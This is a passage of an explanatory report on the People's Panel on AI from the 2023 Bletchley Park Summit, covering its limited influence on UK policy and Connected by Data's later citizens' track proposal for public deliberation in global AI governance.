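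Hopkins was trying to use the faster format in other projects. Connected by Data convened another group, the People's Advisory Panel, for Public Voices in AI, a research project that ran from 2024 to 2025. Its members wrote an opinion piece before a government spending review, arguing that the public should have more say over AI, according to Connected by Data's *Public Voices in AI*. Advice from a panel also had a modest result, the decision to publish research findings as a webtoon, a comic for reading online. University of Sheffield's *Improving AI is reliant on evidence that includes people’s experiences and opinions* credits that decision to a "People's Panel in AI", which probably refers to the later group rather than the Bletchley panel.

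The UK government's plan for a People's Panel on digital ID in 2026 shares a name and a recruitment organisation with the 2023 exercise. Neither is enough to show that officials borrowed the idea, since citizens' panels were common long before 2023.

### Whether any decision changed

No minister or department is known to have accepted, rejected or even acknowledged the Panel's seven recommendations in a public document. Officials may have discussed the Panel privately, and at least one of them, Katie Arthur, had met its members.

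The UK government's *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (2024), its main statement on AI policy, came out three months after the Panel reported and was the obvious place for a reply. Its foreword, executive summary and introduction do not mention the Panel. Ministers said they had drawn on engagement before the Summit, but that engagement had ended by the time the Panel presented anything. The Panel's most distinctive ideas would be the easiest to trace, but those opening sections do not mention a flight recorder for AI models or a training fund paid for by employers.

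The government and the panel partly agreed on binding rules. The government set out a case for future legal requirements on the few companies developing the most capable general-purpose systems, but insisted that it would take its time. This was a step towards the binding law with penalties that panel members had wanted. Many civil society groups also wanted such requirements, and the government's own stated reason was that these systems are hard to regulate sector by sector.

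The organisers of the AI Fringe welcomed signs that the government's statement reflected issues raised at their events, including bias, privacy and skills. But fairness was already one of the five principles in the government's white paper of March 2023, seven months before the Fringe, so the shared concern about bias does not show that the Fringe influenced the statement.

The Panel's recommendation on UK governance also came too late to have influenced a similar call at the Summit itself. The UK government recorded a call for a cross-section of citizens on government advisory boards from Marietje Schaake's roundtable on 1 November, two days before the Panel presented its recommendations. Any influence more likely ran the other way, because the Panel's members heard Schaake speak on 2 November. The official summary of the roundtable does not mention random selection, although Connected by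 Data reported that she had raised calls for it. The UK government published its summaries of the second day's discussions on the same day as the Panel's presentation, and these recommend involving academia and civil society but not public deliberation.

Another roundtable on 1 November, chaired by the government's chief scientific adviser, Angela McLean, had concluded that "we need to hear from the public". In March 2024, McLean spoke at the same AI UK conference as Colling. Computer Weekly reported that, when asked about opportunities for meaningful public engagement, she said she was not aware of any consultation process that would achieve it, and that it would be "very interesting" if there were one. So four months after the Panel called for a continued national conversation, she could not name one. She may have known about the Panel and still given that answer, since it was a single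 event and the question was about what was available at the time.

The Panel's clearest effect was on a decision by its organiser, Connected by Data, which had not planned to keep the group going. The members were so keen to continue that it committed staff time to monthly Zoom meetings until the end of March 2024. Members used the calls to compare how much AI developments were affecting their own areas and to discuss what the group might become. Connected by Data also appealed for sponsors and for invitations to events. It is unclear whether the meetings continued after March. The recommendation to retain the Panel was therefore met for about five months, by a campaign group rather than the state.

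The lack of a government response is not surprising, because no public body had commissioned the exercise. Connected by Data was encouraged by the effect of participatory methods on abortion law. In Ireland, the best-known case, parliament set up the citizens' assembly, received its report and then had to decide what to do with it. The Panel, by contrast, addressed its recommendations to government, industry, academia and civil society, none of which had agreed to respond.

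### A global assembly or many local ones

After the Panel, its organisers worked on how to include the public in decisions that cross borders. In 2024 they held interviews and workshops on the subject and published a report with five options, which Connected by Data's *Global Citizen Deliberation on Artificial Intelligence* introduces:

- a deliberative review of AI summits and scientific reports, which is the Panel's own method on a larger scale;
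- an independent global citizens' assembly on AI;
- local dialogues around the world that follow a common framework, with a global report to combine their findings;
- online platforms that collect views from very large numbers of people;
- an expert body with money to commission deliberation from existing groups.

As an example of the last option, Connected by Data's *OpenGovHub discussion* (2024) suggested paying a standing citizens' assembly on climate change to consider the environmental effects of AI.

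The argument for a global assembly is that neither the technology industry nor any single government can settle questions that affect everyone. A decision by a company in California can change the work of people in Leeds or Nairobi who have no vote there. An assembly with members from many countries would at least bring those people together. But in an assembly of 100 people drawn in proportion to the world's population, the UK would have about one seat. One person could not reflect the range of British opinion, and the same would be true for most other countries.

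Tennison and Davies had earlier argued for working locally because many decisions about AI depend on details that a global process would miss. People might accept software that sends police patrols to streets with a run of burglaries, but object to the same kind of software if it leads to more stop and search in areas with large ethnic minority communities. They might welcome a chatbot that fixes a broadband fault but not one that replaces mental health care. Tennison and Davies also warned that attempts to involve the whole world tend to be shallow and to depend on digital skills that most people lack. They preferred to work through trade unions, school governing boards, patient associations and community groups, which already know the people affected.

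Their examples are persuasive for decisions about how to use AI, but less so for decisions about how to build it. A school's governors can refuse to buy a tutoring program, but they cannot require its developer to test the underlying model for dangerous abilities, which was the kind of problem the Summit was held to discuss. Local dialogues that feed into a global report would cover both kinds of decision. But if 200 groups discuss AI and disagree, whoever writes the report can choose which disagreements to keep, and so has a great deal of influence over what the public appears to have said.

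### The citizens' track

The organisers now propose combining the local and the global through a citizens' track, a standing channel between public deliberation and international meetings on AI. Davies and three co-authors published a white paper on it on 6 July 2026, to coincide with the opening of the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva. Connected by Data, the Ada Lovelace Institute, the University of Sheffield and the Iswe Foundation, which works on citizens' assemblies, all helped write the paper.

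The central idea in Davies's *A Citizens Track on AI Governance* is the "docking point", a place in an official process where leaders commit to hear, consider and engage with the results of public deliberation. This addresses the Panel's biggest weakness. At Bletchley Park, a docking point might have been a half-hour slot for members to present to ministers, with a written reply due a month later. The members would have needed to finish before the Summit ended, so they would have had to start earlier and rely less on the Summit's results.

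A range of public discussions would sit below the docking points. Connected by Data's *Towards a Citizens Track on AI Governance* describes short community conversations, longer community assemblies and formal citizens' assemblies, each needing more preparation than the last. To support the case, the project has compiled a case book of more than 80 participatory processes on AI from the past five years, with over 200,000 participants from more than 95 countries, according to the University of Sheffield. That is an average of about 2,500 people per process, so many participants must have joined processes much larger and probably less demanding than the Panel. The totals show that public engagement on AI is widespread, but not how often it changed a decision.

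In the white paper, the organisers ask leaders to create docking points, funders to pay for both local assemblies and the links to global meetings, and practitioners to share good materials. In their early 2024 briefing, they had already asked for money and a place in official decisions. They were still asking for both more than two years later, which suggests that few people had agreed the first time.

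The Swiss foreign ministry provided some of the seed funding, and Switzerland will host the next AI summit, in Geneva in 2027. According to Davies's *Citizens’ Track on AI Governance*, the campaign held a roundtable at the Geneva Graduate Institute in April 2026 and a workshop at the UN's Geneva headquarters on 8 July to plan practical steps towards that summit. Support from the host country's government is more than the Panel had in 2023, but the campaign does not yet have a place on the agenda, and Davies's summary of the white paper does not name any government or UN body that has agreed to create a docking point.

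Connected by Data has limited time to pursue this because it plans to close in 2027. In *Why we’re winding up in 2027*, its founder, Tennison (2026), explains that she decided at the start that it would last no more than three to five years, because the problems it worked on would change quickly. She also wanted to avoid the kind of rushed closure that leaves a charity's partners to deal with the consequences. The fixed end made it easier to share credit and hand over work, but some funders turned the organisation down because it would not be there to build on what they had paid for.

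The closure is therefore not a judgement on the Panel, but it leaves the citizens' track dependent on its other partners in the year of the Geneva summit. Tennison is considering whether some form of the organisation could continue to host joint projects, including the Participatory AI Research and Practice Symposium, a volunteer-run gathering that the citizens' track partly grew out of. Handing such projects over may be difficult. Connected by Data also coordinates a network of almost 150 people from British civil society who work on data and AI, and it has struggled to persuade any of them to take over running it.
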